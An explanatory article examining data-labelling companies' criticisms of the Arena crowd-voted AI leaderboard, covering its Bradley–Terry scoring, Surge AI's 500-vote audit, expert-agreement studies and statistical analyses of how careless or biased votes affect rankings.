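# Data-labelling companies' criticisms of crowd-voted AI leaderboards

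## How crowd-voted leaderboards work and which companies criticise them

A crowd-voted leaderboard ranks AI models by having many people choose between pairs of anonymous answers. The best known is Arena, a free website where anyone can ask two unnamed language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) a question and vote for the answer they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, and in January 2026 it became Arena. AI developers cite its rankings, and many test unreleased models there under codenames before deciding which version to release.

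Some of the harshest criticism of these rankings comes from data-labelling companies, which recruit and manage people to write, grade or compare the material that AI developers use to train and test their models. These companies regard an Arena vote as annotation, meaning a human judgement recorded as data, and Scale AI, Labelbox, Prolific and Surge AI have each argued that it is poor annotation. They point to different faults, however, and evidence for one fault may be irrelevant to another.

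### One battle, from prompt to ranking

In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, and two models chosen by Arena answer it side by side without their names shown. The visitor votes for the better answer, or keeps chatting with both models until one seems better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the project's founding paper, also describes buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". The models' names appear after the vote, and the visitor's next prompt goes to a new pair, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking, and visitors may vote as often as they like, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

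The design addresses two problems with older methods. People use a ten-point scale differently, so Chiang and colleagues ask only which answer is better. Fixed sets of test questions also tend to leak into the text on which developers train their models. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the project, hoped to reduce that problem with a steady supply of new prompts from real people. However, these prompts have no answer key. Nobody at Arena knows in advance what a good reply to the tomato question would be, and usually only the visitor judges the two replies.

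Before counting the votes, Chiang and colleagues dropped conversations that named a model or its maker, because a voter who knows the source of an answer is no longer judging blind. They also paired models of similar strength more often, because close contests take more votes to settle. In 2025 the site, then called LMArena, said that new and highly ranked models also appear more often than others.

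A pile of battle results is not yet a ranking, because some pairs have met thousands of times and others hardly at all. Arena turns the pile into one score per AI model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength, here a for model A and b for model B, and links the strengths to the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

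Model A's chance of beating model B is one half when their strengths, a and b, are equal, and it approaches 1 as a rises further above b. The chance depends only on the difference between the strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change it. The odds that A beats B are exp(a − b) to 1, so multiplying the odds of A beating B by the odds of B beating C gives the odds of A beating C.

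Readers can check the method by hand using early data from the founding paper. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of 2,564 battles against an older GPT-4, or odds of about 2.1 to 1. The older GPT-4 won 80% of its battles against Mistral 7B, a small open model, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 8.5 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B about 89% of the time. It won 90% of the 144 battles between them. The prediction is not always this close. The same calculation using Mistral Medium instead of the older GPT-4 predicts 94%. Arena therefore uses all the battles at once to find the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. It gives less weight to each vote on a pair it showed often, so that frequent match-ups do not dominate the result.

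Early versions of the site used Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry scores because they are better for statistical estimation. The published numbers still look like chess ratings. They are the strengths multiplied by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), plus a constant. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, and a 200-point lead about 76%.

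The gaps at the top are much smaller than that. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, which gives it an expected win rate of 51% against that model. Its expected win rate against the tenth-placed model, which had 1,501 points, is about 54%. Anything that shifts a few votes in a hundred towards particular models can reorder the top ten.

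Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which battles took place. In the founding paper's method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank. More votes narrow the intervals but don't remove a bias that most voters share. If people tend to reward longer answers, for example, the scores will reflect that tendency however many votes are collected.

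### From student project to company

LMSYS began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000, from some 90,000 users, by January 2024. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website to become more independent, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 its leaders formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. The site then had a million monthly visitors, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, and just over three million votes by Arena's count. In *$100M in eight months*, dated 29 June 2026, the chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. By October the company was reporting tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item on its latest funding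 round. The text leaderboard uses only some of the votes, 9,241,799 on 427 models in the November edition. People also vote on images, video, search results and web pages.

On those figures, more than nine in ten Arena votes were cast after the project became a business, which now sells evaluations to AI developers. This matters for the argument about quality because the votes that Chiang and colleagues reported to be "in good agreement" with those of expert raters were the first quarter of a million, cast by a crowd that was far smaller and perhaps more specialised than today's.

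### What a labelling company does

The labelling firms sell human judgement to many of the same developers. Sacra's investor research *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* groups Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific with several others in what it calls the market for post-training human data. This data consists of judgements and examples that developers use to refine a model after its initial, general training. Raters often compare two answers to one prompt and choose the better one, and the developer then trains the model towards the preferred kind of answer. The task is almost identical to an Arena battle, but the work is managed differently.

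Quality control usually begins with screening raters before they do any work. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) mentions interviews and tests in the rater's subject, including gold tasks, which are items with a known right answer. Firms can also mix gold tasks into ordinary work, where raters can't tell them apart, and track the error rate. Another method is to have several raters judge the same item independently and measure how often they agree. A rater who keeps disagreeing with the others is either careless or seeing something they miss, and a reviewer can find out which. Labelbox collects multiple ratings this way and computes performance figures for its raters as well as for the AI models. Scale AI also puts prompts and ratings through several rounds of review. Raters who keep failing these checks lose the work. These are the industry's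 own descriptions of its practice, and they don't show how well the checks work in a given project.

Little of this quality control carries over to Arena. Gold tasks need a known answer, and overlap needs two people to judge the same item, but each Arena visitor writes their own question and judges the replies alone. Visitors also have no job to lose over careless votes. The remaining controls are statistical. The founding paper includes methods for detecting abnormal voting, so Surge AI's later statement that "there is no quality control" goes too far, but none of those methods resembles a supervisor checking a rater's work.

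Arena disputes that paid, supervised raters would be better. In its 2025 account, LMArena argued that unpaid votes are good because they come from real interest, that nobody feels pressed to vote when unsure, and that its experts are "people you can't hire through labeling firms". The first point has some merit, because a paid rater judges answers to someone else's question and has to guess what that person wanted, while Arena visitors write their own questions and know what they want.

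### Care, knowledge and representation

"Annotation quality" can refer to at least three properties of a vote or the voters, and the dispute is hard to follow unless the reader separates them.

One is care, meaning whether the rater read both answers and thought about them before choosing. Gold tasks and overlap mainly test this, and the remedy for carelessness is to pay, warn or remove raters.

Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. A rater may spend ten minutes on two proofs and still be unable to tell which is valid. The usual remedy is to screen raters for expertise. An Arena visitor is the best authority on what she wanted, but she may have asked because she did not know the answer. If she asks for advice about seedlings, she can tell whether the response is clear and relevant, but she may not learn whether the temperature it gives is correct until after a frost.

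Representation concerns whether the raters, as a group, resemble the people whose preferences the ranking is meant to describe. Even a careful and knowledgeable crowd can completely fail to represent those people. In Chiang and colleagues' data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The remedy is to recruit a sample that mirrors the population, or to correct the results afterwards by post-stratification, which reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. If people under thirty cast 60% of the votes but make up 20% of the public, each of their votes counts as a third of a vote and each vote from anyone else counts as two.

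These properties can conflict. A panel that is representative of the public will include few people who can check a proof, so screening for knowledge makes the panel less representative.

### The critics in order of appearance

Scale AI was the first of these companies to criticise crowd-voted leaderboards. On 29 May 2024 it launched its SEAL leaderboards, on which vetted specialists judge models in fields such as coding and mathematics. It listed "Unverified Expertise" among the problems they would solve, saying that community-based evaluations do not rigorously assess what their evaluators know about the subject. It did not complain in the announcement that voters are lazy. In September 2025 the company added Showdown, its own preference ranking, and turned its attention to who the voters are.

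Labelbox's undated announcement of its own leaderboards appears to date from the second half of 2024, since it describes SEAL as a few months old, though newer scores have been added since. Labelbox objects to Arena's "reliance on non-expert assessments" and thinks that chat-based voting may favour engaging answers over intelligent ones. It also raises a concern unrelated to annotation, that Arena's commercial ties might lead it to share usage data with some developers and not others. In the same passage, Labelbox criticises Scale AI for updating SEAL too rarely and concentrating on language models.

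Prolific, which recruits research participants, also criticised Arena on 23 April 2025. In *Introducing Prolific's human-centered AI model leaderboard*, Banks (2025) faulted Arena for "unverified participants without demographic controls". He added that their tasks vary so widely that the results may not be comparable, and that a preference alone doesn't show why someone liked an answer. Prolific instead asked a sample of about 500 people, chosen and reweighted to match the US population, to each try six models on set everyday tasks and rate them on qualities such as helpfulness and trustworthiness. Prolific continues the argument about representation with its later ranking, HUMAINE.

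Surge AI's criticism was the last to appear, the least polite and the one that drew the most attention. Its post was online by December 2025, and people in the field discussed it widely the following January. Surge AI mainly argues that voters are careless. It says they skim for two seconds, check nothing and click on whatever looks impressive, which teaches developers to produce long answers full of bold type and emojis. It blames the set-up, in which unpaid volunteers have no reason to be thoughtful and nobody removes those who repeatedly miss errors. Surge AI says it examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it gives no measurement to support the two-second figure. Answers in the founding paper's data averaged 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so anyone voting that fast could not have read even one of the two answers they were comparing.

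The four companies would fix Arena in different ways, some of them incompatible. Scale AI and Labelbox want experts to do the judging. Banks criticises existing rankings partly for relying on experts, arguing that technical specialists value different qualities from the general public and use the models differently. A panel built to his specification would not address Scale AI's concern about who is qualified to judge code. Surge AI doubts that any statistical correction can make up for careless voting, and would presumably have the same doubt about reweighting votes by age or country.

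## Surge AI's audit of 500 votes

Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This result is the main evidence in a blog post called "LMArena is a cancer on AI".

The post argues that voters skim answers and check nothing ("They're not even trying"), so false answers win if they look impressive, and developers tune their models for looks, as Meta did with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Surge AI expects this to continue as long as the voters are unpaid and nobody removes the careless ones. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who urged Arena's staff to reflect on whether the site was still worth running, and adds that they should have done so "years ago".

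An audit can test only part of this argument. It can count the votes a second judge would have cast differently, but some of those may come from careful voters who have different tastes or don't know the subject.

The post has changed since it first appeared. Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, dates it to 1 December 2025 and lists its length as 1,585 words. A copy from June 2026 is about half as long and has no note of the changes. It lacks the praise for AI labs that resisted the lure of the rankings, which is mentioned in Plushcap's summary of the longer version, *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. In January 2026 the user jumploops opened a discussion of the post on the forum Hacker News, also titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, where readers quoted wording that is missing from the June copy. One of them gave the post's opening question as whether you would trust a medical system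 measured by which doctor the average internet user would vote for. In the June copy, the user votes "after 2 seconds of listening".

### Dorothy and the cake pans

Surge AI describes two battles in which the voter preferred a false answer. The first was about when Dorothy says a particular line in *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer placed the line at the moment she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it much earlier, when she arrives in Oz.

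In the second battle, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches (π × 4.5²) and the rectangular pan covers 117 (9 × 13), so at equal depth the round pan holds only 54% as much batter. Two round pans would cover 127 square inches, which is close to 117, so the model may have misstated a rule about using two pans.

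A non-expert could spot either error. In the discussion that jumploops opened, one reader pointed out that anyone could settle the first question by watching the first half hour of the film, and the second with some craft paper. The examples therefore support a complaint that voters were careless better than one that they lacked knowledge. They are weaker evidence that voters skimmed, because someone could read both answers closely and still choose the wrong one without checking the facts. Surge AI says the false answer about pans won because it "looked more confident", but this is a guess, since votes don't record voters' reasons.

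Two battles also can't show how common such mistakes are. Surge AI disagreed with about 260 votes but doesn't report how many involved a factual error. It used the heading "52% Wrong", although the text below describes only disagreement. Another reader in the same discussion noted that Arena asks people which answer best fits their needs, and that some may want entertainment or help in winning an argument. That is a fair point about many prompts, but a baker asking whether batter will fit a cake pan needs the right answer.

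### What 52% can mean

If Surge AI drew its 500 votes at random, the true rate of disagreement is between roughly 48% and 56%, allowing only for sampling error. The significance of that rate depends on how many verdicts were possible.

Suppose that the only verdicts were "A is better" and "B is better". A coin would then disagree with Surge AI's judges half the time, so the votes matched their judgement no better than a coin would. Suppose too that each battle has one better answer, that voters pick it with probability v and the judges with probability j, and that the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

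P(agree) = vj + (1 − v)(1 − j) = ½ + ½(2v − 1)(2j − 1)

An agreement rate of one half makes the last product zero, which means v or j must be one half. So at least one group, the voters or the judges, was no better than chance at finding the better answer. Surge AI believes it was the voters, but the audit alone can't confirm that. If its judges were right 90% of the time, voters would have picked the better answer in only about 53% of battles, even at the most favourable end of the sampling range.

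That would not make the votes random. If voters clicked at random, every AI model would win half its battles, but some models on Arena beat others nine times in ten. Voters could still be choosing consistently by something other than what Surge AI's judges valued, such as appearance, as the company alleges.

Arena also has "tie" and "both are bad" buttons, and Surge AI doesn't explain how it treated them. Extra options make agreement by chance less likely. If voters and judges each chose A 35% of the time, B 35% of the time and neither 30% of the time, they would agree by chance in about a third of battles (0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335). Disagreement on 52% of votes would then mean 48% agreement, which is clearly better than chance.

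Arena's researchers measured the effect of ties in *VisionArena* (2024), a study of battles about images. Three doctoral students labelled 100 battles. With ties left out, they agreed with the voters 72% of the time and with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, those figures fell to 56% and 59%. The students therefore disagreed with voters on 44% of battles when ties counted, a figure that could be off by about ten points either way on a sample of 100. That range includes Surge AI's 52%. Arena's researchers presented their figures as evidence that the votes were reliable.

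The same headline number could therefore mean that votes are almost useless as a guide to quality, or that voters agree with experts nearly as much as experts agree with one another. Surge AI could clarify which by publishing its counting rule.

Surge AI leaves out other details of its method too. It says the 500 votes came "from the leaderboard" but doesn't give their dates, languages, subjects or AI models, or explain how it chose them. It says "we" judged them, which could mean one employee or a panel of specialists. It doesn't state whether the judges knew how the visitor had voted, and a judge who suspects the crowd and knows which answer won may look harder for faults in it. It also doesn't report how often its judges agreed with each other, the figure most useful for interpreting the 52%. If two judges differed on 45% of these battles, little of the disagreement with the voters would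 be the voters' fault.

### The 2024 comparison with experts

Chiang and colleagues gave far more detail about their own check in Arena's founding paper. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then the top model, and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley acted as experts. They saw the prompts and answers without knowing which models had written them, and were told to check facts carefully with a search engine. Each battle took them three to five minutes.

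The experts agreed with the voters in 73% to 83% of cases, well above 48%, but the choice of models raised the figure. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than either opponent, so two people who both usually preferred its answers would often agree without having noticed the same things. The paper's win rates can be used to estimate how often. For example, voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 in 81.2% of battles, and the first expert did so in 89.4%. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would both pick GPT-4 Turbo in 72.6% of battles and both pick Llama 2 in 2.0%, agreeing 74.6% of the time. The table compares such estimates with the agreement Chiang and colleagues observed.

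| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Whose verdicts | Observed agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

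The estimates assume that every verdict named a winner, and would probably be lower if some were ties. Even so, they make the founding paper's "high agreement rates" less impressive. On the Llama 2 battles, voters agreed with the first expert no more often than their general preference for GPT-4 Turbo would predict. The voters' best result was with the second expert on the GPT-3.5 battles, where agreement was twelve points above chance. On those same battles, the experts agreed with each other at a rate only four points above chance.

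However, the chance column takes the voters' preference for GPT-4 Turbo as given, when they had to form it without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81% of battles against Llama 2 and 76% against GPT-3.5, while the experts preferred it in 83% to 89%. People who were "not even trying" would have split their votes evenly. The crowd could clearly tell a strong model from a weak one, though somewhat less reliably than fact-checking graduate students could. The paper can't show whether voters did this by reading closely or by general impression.

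Chiang and colleagues also concede part of Surge AI's case. They put the gap between crowd and experts at 5 to 10 percentage points and attribute most of it to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Both sides accept that voters miss errors like the one about cake pans, but they disagree about how often.

### How both results could hold

The two results may differ because they involve different AI models. Voters and experts are more likely to agree when one model is much better than the other, because its answers are usually better. Between equally good models, agreement depends entirely on how people judge the particular answers. Arena favours close match-ups, so a random sample of recent votes would contain many such battles, and agreement on them would be lower even if people voted as carefully as they did in 2023.

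Disagreement also depends on the kind of prompt. When a question has a right answer, two people who check it should agree, but with a poem or a plan there may be nothing to check. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between their experts to such open-ended prompts. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports very low agreement on open-ended prompts even among well-intentioned raters with clear guidelines, whether the models were close in strength or far apart. The researchers warn that low agreement on these prompts doesn't show whether voters were apathetic or really disagreed. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), even pairs of specialists comparing AI-written research ideas agreed on overall quality just 56.8% of the time, with ties counted as half votes. If Surge AI's sample had many open-ended prompts, much of its 52% could be ordinary disagreement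 about taste.

A sample full of factual prompts would be more damaging to Arena, because disagreement on those prompts usually means that somebody is wrong. It would also be less representative of Arena's votes as a whole, as would a sample that Surge AI chose by looking for suspicious results. The crowd has also grown enormously since the 2024 comparison and may now vote differently.

Surge AI may also have asked its judges a stricter question than other auditors have. *SciArena* (2025) describes a separate arena, where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. Three members of the team behind it reviewed a random sample of those votes. Of the 133 votes they graded, they found 98 (73.7%) clearly reasonable and 12 (9.0%) incorrect. The other 23 (17.3%) were acceptable, but a different choice would have been too. An auditor would count many of those 23 as disagreements when asking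 "Would I have voted this way?" but none when asking "Is this vote defensible?" The SciArena reviewers may have been lenient, because they were checking their own project's data and their categories required them to know how each person had voted. Neither their 9% nor Surge AI's 52% is a measure of Arena's error rate.

### How long voters read

No published measurement supports the two-second claim. Reading two typical Arena answers in full would take well over a minute at an ordinary pace, but chatbots usually display their answers as they write them, so people can read along. Someone who votes two seconds after the last word appears may have read everything.

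One recent experiment, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did screen votes by reading time. Visitors compared chatbots that AI agents had trained, in blind battles modelled on Arena's, and their votes counted only if they had had time to read both answers. The team threw out 394 of 1,685 votes (23%) in the first round and 125 of 1,444 (9%) in the second, but some of these failed for other reasons, so the share cast too fast was probably smaller. The team also planted battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Some visitors were at a conference on language models and may have been unusually keen, and noticing an off-topic answer takes only a glance. The results count against the idea that nearly everybody clicks blindly, but they are weak evidence of whether people would catch a false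 claim in a fluent answer.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) offers better support for Surge AI's criticism, using data from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In March 2026, the site began saving money by sometimes reusing a stored answer when a visitor repeated an earlier prompt. It chose at random whether to show a new answer from the AI model, which appeared gradually, or a stored one, which typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds. The study identified 265 texts that had been shown both ways in comparisons where the voter picked a winner. These texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the texts incorrect when they appeared at once.

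People who judged only the content would not have voted this way. Voters can evidently call an answer "incorrect" without checking it. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people skimmed the instant answers or gave them less credit because they seemed to have taken no effort. Many of the prompts were also trivial, such as a request for the capital of France, and people may take more care over questions that matter to them.

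In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the same three researchers, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), looked for signs of inattention on Arena itself. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of AI models that had not changed during that time. If voters were becoming less attentive, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner should have drifted towards one half, but it stayed flat throughout 2024. "Both are bad" votes became more common. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and the researchers found a similar trend when they followed the same voters over time. Either people expected more from AI or they noticed more faults, and neither fits a crowd that had stopped paying attention. However, the data end more than a year before Surge AI's post.

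### What would settle the matter

Arena doesn't appear to have answered Surge AI publicly. It did reply in detail to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 academic paper that criticised how Arena samples and privately tests AI models. Arena disputed several of the paper's claims and said it stood by the platform's "integrity and transparency". That exchange was about fairness between developers and didn't address how carefully people vote. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have re-graded a sample of recent Arena votes.

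A decisive audit would start with a random sample of recent votes, large enough to report separately on close and lopsided pairs and on factual and open-ended prompts. Three qualified raters would judge each battle with the same four buttons as the visitor, without knowing the AI models, the visitor's vote or each other's verdicts. On factual prompts, they would mark each answer as correct or incorrect, with a source, before choosing between them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for software that grades answers about images, used a similar sequence. Better instructions raised the share of comparisons on which its raters didn't contradict one another from 63% to 75%, so the auditors should publish their instructions too.

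The key comparison is between how often the raters agree with voters and how often they agree with each other on the same battles. If raters matched each other on 85% of factual prompts but matched voters on only 55%, Surge AI would be largely right about the errors. If the two rates were close, its 52% figure would mostly reflect taste or the way it counted ties. Distinguishing careless voters from ignorant ones would also require data on how long each visitor spent before voting, which Arena is best placed to supply. The auditors could take a second sample from the votes that most influence the ranking. MIT's *Study* (2026) describes a fast method for finding them.

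With 1,000 battles, the margin of error on each overall rate would be about three percentage points. At four minutes per judgement, the middle of the range that Chiang and colleagues reported, three raters would need 200 hours in total.

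## What careless votes do to a ranking

The Arena ranking could still be right even if many votes were careless, because the effect depends on what careless voters do instead of reading. Random clicks add noise, meaning errors that favour no model in particular, and collecting more votes reduces its effect. Voters who pick whichever answer looks better add bias, meaning errors that keep favouring the same models, and more votes don't reduce it. Surge AI mostly alleges bias, since it says voters fall for length, bold type and emojis, but its 52% disagreement figure doesn't distinguish bias from noise.

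### Votes cast at random

Suppose model A wins 64% of its battles against model B when everyone votes carefully, which gives it a lead of 100 points on Arena's scale. Now suppose 30% of voters toss a coin instead. A wins 64% of the careful votes and half of the coin tosses:

0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.598

A's win rate drops to 59.8% and its lead to about 69 points, but it stays ahead. If p is A's win rate among careful voters and r is the share of coin tosses, A's overall win rate is:

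½ + (1 − r)(p − ½)

If a proportion r of the votes are coin tosses, A's margin over one half shrinks by that proportion. Unless every vote is a coin toss, A still comes out ahead once there are enough votes for chance to average out.

Careless votes do make the ranking take longer to settle. If every vote is careful, about 45 battles would on average give a 95% confidence interval that just excludes a tie. If 30% of the votes are coin tosses, it takes about 96. For two models whose careful votes would split 51 to 49, the numbers are about 9,600 and 19,600. In both cases, roughly doubling the number of votes makes up for the noise, and a site with tens of millions of monthly visitors can collect that many.

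The same reasoning applies to a whole leaderboard if every model gets the same share of random votes. When all pairs count equally, a model's place in a Bradley–Terry ranking depends only on its average win rate, and random votes pull every average towards one half by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. The order can change when some models get a larger share of random votes than others. Suppose A beats a third model, C, in 64% of careful votes, and B beats C in 62%. If 30% of the votes on A are random but only 10% of those on B, A's win rate against C falls to 59.8% and B's to 60.8%, which puts B ahead. This could happen if publicity for one new model brought in many casual visitors.

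### Votes cast on looks

Now take the same two models, but suppose that half the voters choose on looks and that B's answers look better, so these voters pick A only 30% of the time:

0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.47

A now wins 47% of battles and is about 21 points behind a model that careful voters would put 100 points below it.

If q is A's win rate among people who vote on looks, the order reverses once their share of the votes exceeds (p − ½)/(p − q), which in this example is 0.14/0.34, or 41%. The threshold is much lower in close contests. If careful votes would split 51 to 49, as they might between the top two models on Arena's November leaderboard, and looks favoured the weaker model as strongly as in this example, the threshold would be 0.01/0.21, or about 5%.

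Extra votes make this error harder to notice. After 100 battles, the 95% interval for A's win rate would run from about 37% to 57%, so a cautious reader wouldn't say which model was better. After 10,000 battles, it would run from about 46% to 48%, and B would look like the clear winner. The careful voters' figure of 64% is outside both intervals.

Statisticians call this the Big Data Paradox, a name Xiao-Li Meng introduced in 2018. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives it for election polls. If the bias stays constant as the sample grows, the error relative to the poll's stated uncertainty grows with the square root of the sample size, so a larger poll makes people more confident in a wrong result.

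*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey that the Delphi group ran through Facebook during the pandemic. The survey had so many respondents that its confidence intervals were tiny, and they had almost no chance of containing the true vaccination rate. In March 2021 its ranking of the US states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The Axios-Ipsos survey had the widest intervals of those compared, but it was accurate, apparently because it collected its answers with less bias. This supports the labelling companies' general argument that a small panel can be more accurate than a huge crowd if the panel is less biased, but it doesn't show that their own panels are less biased.

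### What happens when 10% of votes are bad

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal used real Arena data to test the effect of bad votes. They describe three kinds. Apathetic voters click at random because they have no reason to take care. Adversarial voters deliberately promote one model. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best with an open-ended question but have no clear reason to prefer either answer.

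For the first two kinds, the researchers took about 55,000 published votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then replaced some of the votes, either with random ones or with votes for a chosen model, and recalculated the ranks. They did this for three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random | 10% rigged in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
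| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. Random votes changed the order here, but not in the coin-toss example, because these models had relatively few votes. The three together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so they had at most about 1,800 votes each on average. Randomising a tenth of 1,800 votes typically changes a model's number of wins by nine or ten. That changes its win rate by half a percentage point, or its score by about four points on Arena's scale, which can move it several places where several models are within a few points of each other.

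The directions in which the models moved also suggest chance. Llama 2 13B fell two places when 5% of the votes were random and rose five when 10% were, while Mistral 7B only fell. When the bad votes all favoured one model, by contrast, each of the three models rose at the 10% level, and two rose much further than any model had moved with random votes.

The simulation therefore fits the coin-toss example, because random votes reordered models that 55,000 votes had not clearly separated. That public sample was a small part of Arena's data, which had reached about two million votes by October 2024. On the November 2026 text leaderboard, which averages some 43,000 battles per model, randomising 10% of the votes would typically move a score by less than one point, apart from the general shrinking of the gaps between scores. New models are more exposed because they have fewer votes. Under Arena's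 *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, though most get more. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about 21 points either way, and the tenth-placed model in November was only 26 points behind the first.

### Why apathetic voters are hard to find

Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real voters are apathetic. Disagreement with other voters would not identify them on open-ended prompts, because the study's own careful raters also disagreed on those prompts.

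Those raters were four computer science undergraduates, who compared AI answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They judged each answer's thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately, which should be easier than giving one overall verdict. Their agreement never exceeded 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and five of the twenty values were below zero.

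Zhao and colleagues see some value in arbitrary votes. If the leading models answer many everyday questions about equally well, near-even votes on those questions accurately reflect that. The votes become a problem when such questions displace those on which the models differ.

Apathetic voters may be easier to detect than individual apathetic votes. Careful voters who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more closely on which models are better overall, so a person whose many votes don't produce a sensible ranking stands out. *am-ELO* (2025) describes a related method that estimates each rater's ability along with the models' scores and adjusts the rater's influence accordingly. In simulations, the method identified anomalous raters and cut the inconsistency of the scores to 30% of its level under traditional Elo ratings.

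Such methods can only compare voters with each other, because there is no answer key. That works for random clicking, which doesn't follow other people's votes. But if most voters share a bias towards confident, well-formatted answers, someone who checks the facts and votes against those answers could look unreliable.

### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues from MIT and IBM found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top model. In those votes, one version of GPT-4 Turbo had lost to Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those two losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4 Turbo to rank first. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

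The team ran the same check on other rankings, including one of basketball teams.

| Ranking | Judge | Removals needed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, text | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, images | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web pages | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
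| Arena, search | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

A labelling company could cite the last row of the table in its favour. MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions, and its expert-judged ranking was by far the sturdiest of those based on human votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that both the experts and the questions helped. The rest of the table suggests that the questions, or the choice of models, mattered more than the experts. MT-bench was nearly as sturdy when an AI model did the judging, and it covers only six models, so there are fewer close neighbours to swap places. The basketball ranking was almost as fragile as Arena's, although no one suspects careless scorekeeping. A ranking is fragile in this sense whenever its top two contestants are nearly level.

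The team also searched specifically for the two votes whose removal would do the most damage to the result. The finding means that the votes gave almost no reason to prefer one version of GPT-4 Turbo to the other, so placing one of them first suggested a difference where there was hardly any. It does not mean that two careless votes put the wrong model on top.

Arena now gives readers some warning of this by publishing a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which shows the best and worst positions the model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals. Models with overlapping spreads count as tied. This is a reasonable way to report noise, though Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing a few votes could sometimes displace a sole leader even when the ranking used confidence intervals. The spread does not reveal bias. In the example of votes cast on looks, after 10,000 battles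 B's spread would be first to first and A's would be second to second.

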